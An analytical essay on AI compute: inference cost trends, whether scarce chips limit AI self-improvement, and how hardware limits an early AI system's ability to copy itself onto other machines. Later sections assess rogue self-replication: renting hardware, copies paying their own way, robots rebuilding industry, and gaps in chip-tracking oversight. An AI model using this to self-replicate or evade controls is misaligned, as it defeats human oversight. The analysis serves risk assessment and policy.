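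According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), new abilities often need long and expensive reasoning at first, but their price should fall five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a job that cost $50,000 when an AI could first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its price per token was higher, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months.

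Another reply to Ord, *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, points out that larger tasks naturally take more compute. If an AI does a job ten times as long for ten times the money, its cost relative to a person's is unchanged. Ord's argument depends on a rise in the AI's cost for each hour of work a person would need to do the same task. He finds moderate evidence of such a rise, but from only a few models with uncertain prices.

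Epoch seems right that a high price for a particular ability is usually temporary, and Ord seems right that the newest abilities may be expensive when they first appear. Epoch adds that prices may not keep falling so fast. Models below a certain size probably can't handle long and varied work, and small models trained to imitate larger ones are often less reliable than their benchmark scores suggest. An early system's general ability might therefore take longer to become cheap than the ability to reach a given score on a single benchmark.

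### Whether better AI will make chips more expensive

These forecasts assume that chips do not become much more expensive. Dwarkesh Patel argues that better AI will drive up their price, because buyers will pay more for a chip that can do more valuable work. If an H100 could run a human-level software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries, about 15 times its recent short-term rental price.

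The supply of compute may not grow fast enough to prevent this. Patel estimates that AI companies' compute triples each year. Better chips multiply it by 1.4, new factories by 1.2, and a shift of production from other devices to AI by 1.8. He expects that shift to reach its limit by about the end of 2027, when AI chips will take 86% of the output of one advanced manufacturing process. Better chips and new factories alone would then increase compute only about 1.7-fold per year.

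SemiAnalysis' *AI value capture* reports that the price of renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 40% from its low in October 2025. But it also claims that newer chips produce 30 times as many tokens per second on the most demanding models as the previous generation did a year earlier. If that is even roughly right, the price of a token can fall while the rent for a chip rises.

The salary comparison gives the most that a buyer would pay, and the actual rent could be far lower. Patel doubts that ten million additional engineers would reduce the value of each one, because economists generally find that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, but he admits that such a large and sudden increase might. He also notes that the biologist Paul Ehrlich lost a bet that the prices of a set of metals would rise between 1980 and 1990. Patel thinks compute is harder to expand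 or replace than those metals were, but he expects prices to fall again once robots can build computers from raw materials.

If the rent for chips rose 15-fold, it would cancel about two and a half years of algorithmic progress at a threefold gain per year. An early system could then remain too expensive for many uses even as it needed less compute, because its owners would use the chips for whatever work earned the most.

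## Whether scarce computation would stop an AI from improving itself

An early system's chips would be valuable for AI research. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who could then look for still better algorithms. In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. But a company that had automated its research would still have to test its ideas by training models on a limited number of chips. If that number stayed fixed, progress could accelerate, or it could slow down because the company couldn't run enough experiments.

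It is reasonable to treat the supply of chips as fixed for the first year or two, because new factories and data centres take years to build. A company can start using a better algorithm almost immediately.

AI research needs two main inputs, labour and compute for experiments. Labour is the work of thinking up ideas, writing code and interpreting results, whether people or AI systems do it. Laboratories use the compute to test whether ideas work. Automation could make labour abundant, since the cluster that trained an early system might run many thousands of copies of it. Whether scarce compute would then stop an AI from improving itself depends on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

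### How labour and experiments combine

Economists often describe such cases with a constant-elasticity production function. If K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and both have equal weight, research effort is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, so that F is 1, and then adds labour without adding compute. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and F = 2 ÷ (1 + 1/L). If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and F = (½ + ½√L)². If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

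| Units of labour | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

Even unlimited labour at most doubles research effort if the elasticity is 0.5, whereas a million units of labour raise it about 250,000-fold if the elasticity is 2. Economists call the inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

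An elasticity below 1 always limits what labour can achieve, but the limit may be high. With equal weights and one unit of compute, the limit is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. With an elasticity of 2, the formula implies that a million units of labour would achieve almost as much with no compute as with one unit. That is hard to believe of a field that advances mainly by experiment, so a high elasticity measured under ordinary conditions may not hold when labour becomes extremely abundant.

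### When the loop runs away

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into a model of algorithmic progress. If A is the quality of the algorithms, it improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ,

where θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next step. If it is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work.

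Once AI can replace human researchers completely, better algorithms let a fixed number of chips run proportionally more of them, so L grows with A. Whitfill and Wu show that growth then becomes explosive under these conditions, where γ is the weight on compute:

- **σ below 1:** φ > 1
- **σ equal to 1:** φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1
- **σ above 1:** φ + λ > 1

Suppose φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8 and the weights are equal. If σ is above 1, the sum is 1.2 and progress accelerates without limit. If σ is 1, the sum is 0.8 and the growth rate eventually falls. If σ is below 1, the growth rate also falls, because research effort approaches its ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find. Algorithms would still improve, but ever more slowly.

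If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ to be above 1. But if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. In their model, the prospects for an explosion on fixed chips therefore depend mainly on whether σ is above or below 1.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that wants the most research for its money will then buy more compute per researcher. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, the company will buy about three times as much compute per researcher when σ is 0.5, and about 380 times as much when σ is 2.58.

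The data are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the baseline model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a model in which experiments must grow in size as the largest models do. Its second input is the number of near-frontier-size experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

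The two results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-size experiment rose. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest training run uses a thousand times as much of it, an experiment of that size costs a hundred times as much. In the baseline model, companies shifted spending towards an input that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace researchers. In the frontier model, they shifted spending towards an input whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that researchers couldn't readily replace it.

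Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | Elasticity, baseline model | Elasticity, frontier-experiment model |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction based on local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

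They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But with the different compute prices, the baseline estimate falls below 1, the threshold that matters for an explosion. The margins of error for this estimate and the one for 2020 onwards both include 1. An elasticity of 0.89 would still allow a very large acceleration, because with equal weights the ceiling would be roughly 300 times the starting effort.

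The weakest part of the data is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. They took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of possible frontier-size experiments is therefore constant in their data, although the frontier model is supposed to measure the effect of changes in that number. The model's excellent fit is also less impressive than it looks, because the same figures for training compute appear on both sides of the equation.

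Whitfill and Wu's ratio of research to training compute may be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That nine-to-one ratio is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu used, though the two sources may separate research from training differently. If their ratio is off by the same factor every year, the estimated elasticity doesn't change. But if the true ratio rose over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong.

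The estimates also rely on headcounts that include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The companies had far less labour than automated research would provide, so the estimates are weak evidence of how the inputs would combine with that much labour.

The choice between the two models depends on how much researchers can learn about a large AI system from a small experiment. Barnett's finding that about half of 36 innovations needed little compute supports the baseline model, while the evidence for scale-dependent gains supports the frontier model. Better extrapolation from small experiments would remove the bottleneck in the frontier model, but better algorithms don't, because they improve the experiments and the main training run by the same factor. A laboratory that could learn as much from a run one thousandth the size could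 do a thousand experiments in place of one. Whitfill and Wu assume that skill at extrapolation stays constant, but AI researchers might improve it.

### How fast the loop could go without a compute bottleneck

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from the case in which AI has taken over all the research and compute is no obstacle. The outcome then depends on the returns to research effort,

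r = λ/β,

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and equals 1 − φ in Whitfill and Wu's notation. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. This is the same condition that Whitfill and Wu derive for an elasticity above 1.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1. To work out what the estimates imply, they average the underlying figures, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of algorithmic quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so every doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

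4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Their λ of 1.40 is higher than Whitfill and Wu's model allows, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

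The calculation also leaves too little time for large training runs. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that a large run can take three months or more. Developers could improve an existing model between large runs or make the runs shorter, but nobody knows how much either would help. In a theoretical paper from 2026, Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the time needed for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. He also finds that growth could be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

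Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence on compute is mixed. They accept that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. But they point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, as they did to find scaling laws, and might learn to do it better. They also warn that the estimates of r may credit researchers with gains that came from growing compute, in which case r would be lower if the number of chips were fixed. The estimates also leave out other factors, such as improvements in post-training, that could make r higher.

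Even without these doubts, an r of 1.2 to 1.9 is enough only if labour can replace experiments fairly easily. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and the two have equal weights, Whitfill and Wu's condition becomes r > 2, which is above all three central estimates.

### The research that AI cannot do

An early system may be unable to do some research tasks at all. Tadepalli calculates how much this would hold back a laboratory that had unlimited effective compute for running AI researchers. If L is human labour and AI can do a share α of the tasks, research effort cannot exceed

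L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

Here σ measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another, so it is a different elasticity from the one between labour and experiments. With 90% of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, the bound is

L ÷ 0.1² = 100L,

or a hundred times what the human researchers could do alone. An elasticity of 0.5 works like adding up the time each task takes. The automated tasks take no time, and the people, who now all work on the remaining tenth, finish it ten times as fast. The whole job therefore takes a hundredth of the time.

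The bound rises quickly as AI automates more tasks. At the same elasticity, it is 4L with half the tasks automated and 10,000L with 99% automated. But a laboratory with limited chips would fall short of the bound. With 90% of tasks automated, even AI labour equal to 81 times the human workforce would give a research effort of only 50L.

Tadepalli concludes that an acceleration can sustain itself on fixed chips only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the work AI researchers do per unit of compute and the limit set by human labour. His central estimates are that each doubling multiplies the work per unit of compute by 2.1 and the human limit by about 11. He bases the second figure on METR's time horizons, and estimates that each doubling of the length of task AI can do automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

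Efficiency is therefore more likely to be the obstacle, and its margin is tiny. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion. The inputs are uncertain, and his model leaves out compute for experiments.

The case for a self-sustaining loop would also be much weaker if most efficiency gains depended on scale. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold per year, but the scale-independent gains that Gundlach's group found in training were only about 9% per year. At that rate, doubling research would raise efficiency by about 7%, and the loop would die out. Those gains are for training models rather than running them, so the comparison is rough.

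Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. But in their model, higher economic output pays for further research, so a growing economy can relieve shortages. The result doesn't show that an AI could keep improving itself using only the chips its laboratory already has.

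### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues look for a threshold that we can compare with present AI systems. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and research effort produces still better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to enough research to produce a further improvement of more than 1%.

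They measure capability on Epoch's index of benchmarks, where a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They estimate that a 1% increase in research inputs improves algorithmic efficiency by about 1%, because both have roughly tripled each year. For self-improvement to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points must therefore raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% for each full point.

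To see whether AI has reached that threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Passing the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop was probably weaker than 9% implies. But the threshold is also uncertain. It would fall from 15% to about 8% if the returns to research were 1.9, the top of the range Chan and colleagues cite. In a METR research note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Recent models also seem to add more research productivity per point than earlier ones did.

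Even a loop that passed the threshold might run only briefly. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process uses almost no compute, training is nearly twice as efficient, and further gains must come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, as when it makes existing code faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

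They also consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. With a fixed supply of chips, capability would then stop rising however good the algorithms became. But past algorithms may have depended on scale partly because developers expected their compute to keep growing and chose ideas that would benefit from it. Researchers who knew they would get no more chips might look for different improvements.

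### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its models and that this is speeding up its work. It also says that AI could eventually design its own successor without human help "given enough compute", but that this has not happened yet. According to Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

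The overall pace has risen much less. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR studied the question from inside the company between August and October. According to the website Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

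These findings are compatible. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it contributed a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8. METR also found that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

Tadepalli's bound gives a similar figure. With 26% of the work automated and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, research effort can be at most 1 ÷ 0.74², or about 1.8 times what people could do alone. The match is partly luck, because people still supervise the automated work and AI helps them with the rest. But the bound shows why a company can automate a quarter of its research and see only a modest change in pace.

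Faster AI progress does not prove that there is a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, and AI systems were doing little research on their own at the time.

The observed speedup also does not show whether labour can replace experiments. If AI had multiplied research labour by four while compute stayed the same, and labour and compute had equal weights, research effort would have risen 1.6-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, twofold at 1 and 2.25-fold at 2. All three are within the range that METR considers plausible. A stronger test would need a much greater imbalance between labour and compute.

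### Experiments that would measure the elasticity

A laboratory could create that imbalance deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. This would avoid the main weakness of company records, in which wages, prices, headcounts and the size of training runs all changed together.

Such a trial would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI labour instead. They also suggest a cheaper survey, which would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey could show which input managers consider scarcer, but it would measure σ poorly, because few managers could estimate their team's output precisely enough. In the earlier table, doubling labour raises research effort to 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and to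 1.46 if it is 2.

At ten times the labour, the same elasticities multiply research effort by 1.8 and 4.3, a difference that a trial could detect. A company could get equally clear results by cutting a team's compute to a tenth and leaving its labour unchanged. The team's research effort would fall to 18% at an elasticity of 0.5, but only to 43% at an elasticity of 2. The trial would have to last long enough for the team to change how it worked, since researchers who lose most of their chips may need time to learn to design smaller experiments.

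A trial on small models could still miss the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's frontier model. To test for it, the company would have to try the teams' best ideas in much larger training runs and count how many still helped. If teams with little compute found ideas that worked as well at large scale, the baseline model would be closer to the truth. If most of their ideas failed there, extra AI researchers would help little without more chips. Companies could also publish how much compute they used for experiments and for final training runs in each past year. Those figures would replace the assumed one-to-three ratio without a new experiment.

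## How hardware limits an early system's ability to spread

An early system could get around its developer's shortage of chips if copies of it ran on other people's machines. People sometimes imagine it spreading like a computer virus. The Slammer worm of 2003 was only 376 bytes long and ran on ordinary servers. It infected about 75,000 of them, most within ten minutes.

The usual reason to doubt that an early AI system could spread quickly is that it needs hardware. Copying a model's parameters is easy, but a copy can run only on a machine with enough memory and processing power. Such machines are few, expensive and in demand, so an early system should spread slowly, if at all. The strength of this argument depends mostly on how much hardware each copy needs.

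### The hardware for one copy

The open-weight Kimi K2 models from the Chinese company Moonshot have about a trillion parameters, which would occupy about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second could copy a file of this size in only about 13 minutes, even though it is more than two billion times as long as the Slammer worm.

Running the copy is harder. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the copy needs at least 13 of them, since its parameters alone fill 12.5. Newer chips hold more but cost more to rent. The table uses 28 November 2026 prices from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) and the October 2026 list prices of the cloud company Nebius from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

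| Chip | Memory | Chips for 1,000 GB | Total rent per hour, EconoTimes | Total rent per hour, Nebius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 13 | $38 | $59 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 8 | $55 | $43 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 6 | $57 | $51 |

At the lowest of these prices, one running copy costs about $336,000 a year. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 would roughly halve that cost.

Thirteen H100s would leave only 40 gigabytes for the text the copy is working on. Providers usually rent H100s in machines of eight, so renting two machines is more practical. Together they cost $47 an hour at EconoTimes' price and have 280 gigabytes to spare. If each copy needs 7 gigabytes of working memory, as in the earlier training-cluster example, 40 copies can share one set of parameters. Running the first copy costs nearly the full $47 an hour, but adding the other 39 costs almost nothing extra, so the average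 is about $1.20 an hour per copy.

A model that fits on one gaming card is far cheaper to host than one that needs a full server. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* gives Chinese rental prices from September 2026. An RTX 4090, a gaming card, cost 1.92 yuan an hour, or under 30 US cents. An H200 server, which normally has eight chips, cost about 134,000 yuan a month. That is about 184 yuan an hour, nearly a hundred times as much.

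A great deal of ability now fits on hardware that hobbyists own. The RTX 4090 graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with 35 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a model of that size, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in February 2026, about the same as the 144.7 of Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model six months earlier. Both scores have margins of error of several points, and benchmarks can make small models look more reliable than they are.

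A machine without AI chips can sometimes run a large model too. Suppose an ordinary server has enough memory for the trillion parameters and reads it at 400 gigabytes per second. If the model uses every parameter for each token, a token takes 2.5 seconds, over twenty times slower than Cannell's estimate of nine tokens per second for human thought. A mixture-of-experts model that used only a twentieth of its parameters for each token could produce about eight tokens per second. So the lack of AI chips mainly limits how fast copies run and how many can run together.

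### How many machines there are

Another way to estimate how much hardware a copy needs is to divide a company's chips by the number of copies it can run. If a company has 15% of the world's AI chips and can run a million copies of its best system, each copy uses roughly a ten-millionth of the world's chips. These figures are close to those for the fictional leading company in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress.

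Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. A ten-millionth of that is about two H100s. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports that capacity grows 3.3-fold per year. At that rate, the same share would be about five H100s by the end of 2026.

Two chips are fewer than the 13 calculated above because the company's copies share their parameters, whereas a copy running alone has to store all of them. The share of the world's chips is therefore a good guide to the processing power a copy uses, but it may understate how large a machine must be to hold one.

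The world has many places where a copy could run. Sixteen million H100s would make 1.2 million groups of 13. If a copy needed 1,000 chips, there would still be enough for 16,000 groups, though the chips in each group would also need fast connections between them. Suitable machines are few only in comparison with the billions of ordinary computers and phones.

According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Many more organisations use it, because much of it is for rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading AI developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s in December 2025, which leaves over 60% of the compute in operation for everyone else.

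Demand for these chips is high. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that put the 2026 rise in rents at 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the older H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in the AI boom, but prices also rose at Nebius and in SemiAnalysis's rental index.

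Unlike a lack of memory, high rents can be overcome with money. A person doing skilled work earns around $100 an hour. A system that could do the same work would earn more than the $47 an hour it costs to rent two H100 machines, if someone would pay it the same wage as a person.

### Could a population of copies pay its way?

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR found no decisive barrier to AI systems outside human control growing into a population equivalent to thousands or millions of people. The authors disagreed about whether such a population would reach the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, and METR gave the scenario lower priority. METR was judging future systems, and both the models and the chip market have changed a great deal since then.

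In the trillion-parameter example, 16 chips run 40 copies, so 10,000 H100s could run 25,000. At $2.95 per chip-hour, they would cost about $260 million a year, as much as a medium-sized company might spend. A million copies would need 400,000 H100s and over $10 billion a year. A system that earns well could therefore probably afford thousands of human-equivalents, but it would need the income of a very large corporation to run millions, unless each copy became much cheaper to run.

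Laboratory tests since 2024 have shown that some AI models can copy themselves to other computers and start the copies. However, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that this is not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos because it needs far too much hardware.

Some people doubt that a population of copies could pay for its hosting even if it could do valuable work. It would have to outbid other buyers for chips, and OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026. Established companies can use equally good or better models and spread the cost of running each copy across many users. As more of them sell the same kind of work, the price of that work should fall towards the cost of the hardware. A system with higher costs than its rivals would then earn too little to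 pay its rent, even if its abilities would have seemed impressive a few years earlier.

But the system only has to cover its costs, not match those companies' profits. If 40 copies each earned $2 an hour, they would bring in $80 an hour, well above the $47 rent. If Dwarkesh Patel is right that an H100 able to run a software engineer could rent for $250,000 a year, the two machines would cost about $457 an hour, and each copy would need to earn about $11 an hour. Future models may also need less hardware for the same work. The objection also assumes lawful business, where competition is strongest.

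The objection seems convincing against fast growth, which needs income well above the rent, but much weaker against a small population that merely survives. Such a population would have little chance of overtaking the leading developers while they continued their research. With 10,000 H100s, it would have less than 1% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If the developers stopped or slowed down for safety reasons, a system that kept improving itself could start to catch up.

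### How long the limit lasts

Suppose an early system needs 1,000 chips to run, and the compute needed for its level of ability falls by a constant factor g each year. It will fit on one chip after

log(1,000) ÷ log(g) years.

This gives 6.3 years if g is 3 and 3.9 years if g is 6. The threefold rate matches Gundlach's group's estimate of the effect of better algorithms on the cost of running models. The sixfold rate comes from Epoch AI's study of training compute, so it may be too high for running models. Better chips would shorten the time, and the B200 already has 2.4 times the memory of the H100.

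The process could be much slower because some gains depend on scale, and a system small enough for one chip benefits less from designs such as the transformer. If the only gain were the 9% a year that Gundlach's group found at every scale, getting from 1,000 chips to one would take 80 years.

Eighty years is almost certainly too long, because a small model made by distillation gets some of the benefit of a large computer without needing one to run. But it may lose the breadth and reliability that made the original system generally intelligent.

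The yearly rates describe only computation, but memory also limits where a system can run. A mixture-of-experts system could come to need very little computation per token and still have too many parameters to fit in a gaming card's memory.

Hardware is only one barrier to running an advanced system elsewhere. Developers of closed models also keep the parameters secret, but their lead over open-weight models is short. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

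The lag is longer by some measures. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber abilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also applies to Epoch's index, the real lag is closer to eight months.

Even eight months is much shorter than the four to six years in the calculation. If these patterns continued, people outside the leading companies could download a model comparable to an early system within a year, but for several years they would need a large and expensive group of machines to run it. During that time, hardware would limit the spread of such models more than secrecy would. However, developers might stop releasing the parameters of their most capable models, which would make secrecy last longer.

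The discussion so far assumes a fixed level of ability. By the time a human-level system fits on one chip, the largest computers will probably run far more capable systems, which could help protect people from it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes doubts that the owners of these stronger systems would use them for protection. He points to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and which many clever people and powerful institutions have so far failed to ban. The damage a system can do may also depend on its own abilities, whether or not more capable systems exist. If he is right, human-level systems on cheap hardware would be dangerous even in a world with much stronger ones.

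### Living without human industry

A system that has spread widely still depends on people to generate electricity, replace worn-out chips and mine the metals for new ones. Byrnes argues that a power-seeking system would have less reason to harm civilisation if it could not keep running without it. Whether robots could replace those people depends partly on how many chips it takes to control a robot.

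Byrnes imagines an almost empty world containing one AI server, a solar cell and a robot that the AI controls remotely. The robot builds a second one from salvaged parts, the two build two more, and the number keeps doubling. If controlling each robot takes the equivalent of one gaming graphics card, existing hardware could control a large workforce. If it takes 10,000 high-end chips per robot, Byrnes says, the story "basically falls apart".

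Applied to the chips operating at the end of 2025, his two cases look like this:

| Chips per robot | Robots the world's chips could control | Electricity for each robot's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million | about 1.1 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | about 11 megawatts |

The electricity figures are based on OpenAI's disclosed capacity, 1.9 gigawatts for chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. One chip would use about as much power as a small electric heater. If each robot needed 10,000 chips, a power station could supply only a handful of robots, and fewer than eleven doublings of the robot population would use up every AI chip in the world. The robots would then have to rebuild chip manufacturing, one of the most complicated industries, with only about as many robots as a large school has students.

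The second case may be too pessimistic about robots. Much of what a robot does, such as walking or gripping a part, requires far less than a human-level mind. One large system could plan the work while small programs controlled the movements, so each robot could need far fewer chips than a human-level mind does.

Having enough chips to control 16 million robots would not prove that the robots could keep an industrial economy going. Byrnes does not try to determine how few machines and materials it would take to rebuild one. His argument shows only that the answer depends in important part on how much hardware each mind needs. An early system that needed hundreds of chips per copy would depend on people for a long time, even if it could cause them great harm.

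### What tracking chips could do

If human-level AI runs only on large groups of expensive chips, governments can watch those chips. The most developed U.S. proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes the bill's purpose as stopping the smuggling of chips to China. Although it was not written to contain AI systems, such tracking could also help authorities find large groups of chips in unexpected places.

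One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A committee version of the bill from March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), also lists periodic inspections as one option and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the inspections could be announced in advance, so a company could move chips away before the inspectors arrived.

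The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it.

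Location checks do not reveal what program a chip runs, so an unauthorised copy of an AI system on a rented machine in an approved data centre would pass them all. Rules on rented computing are more relevant because they concern who uses the chips. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a Commerce Department rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, that requires licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres supplying significant computing power to companies based in China. Like location checks, this rule was designed for trade controls. To limit the spread of an AI system, cloud companies would have to check customers everywhere and know something about the programs they ran. The concentration of ownership would help, since rules for five companies would cover most of the world's AI compute.

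Any such policy needs a cut-off for the amount of hardware it covers. If a copy needs 1,000 chips, inspectors can concentrate on data centres and ignore almost everyone else. If it needs 13, they would also have to monitor small companies and university departments, and if it needs only one gaming card, private homes as well. Byrnes noted in January 2023 that people had already bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s, apparently most of them for home computers.

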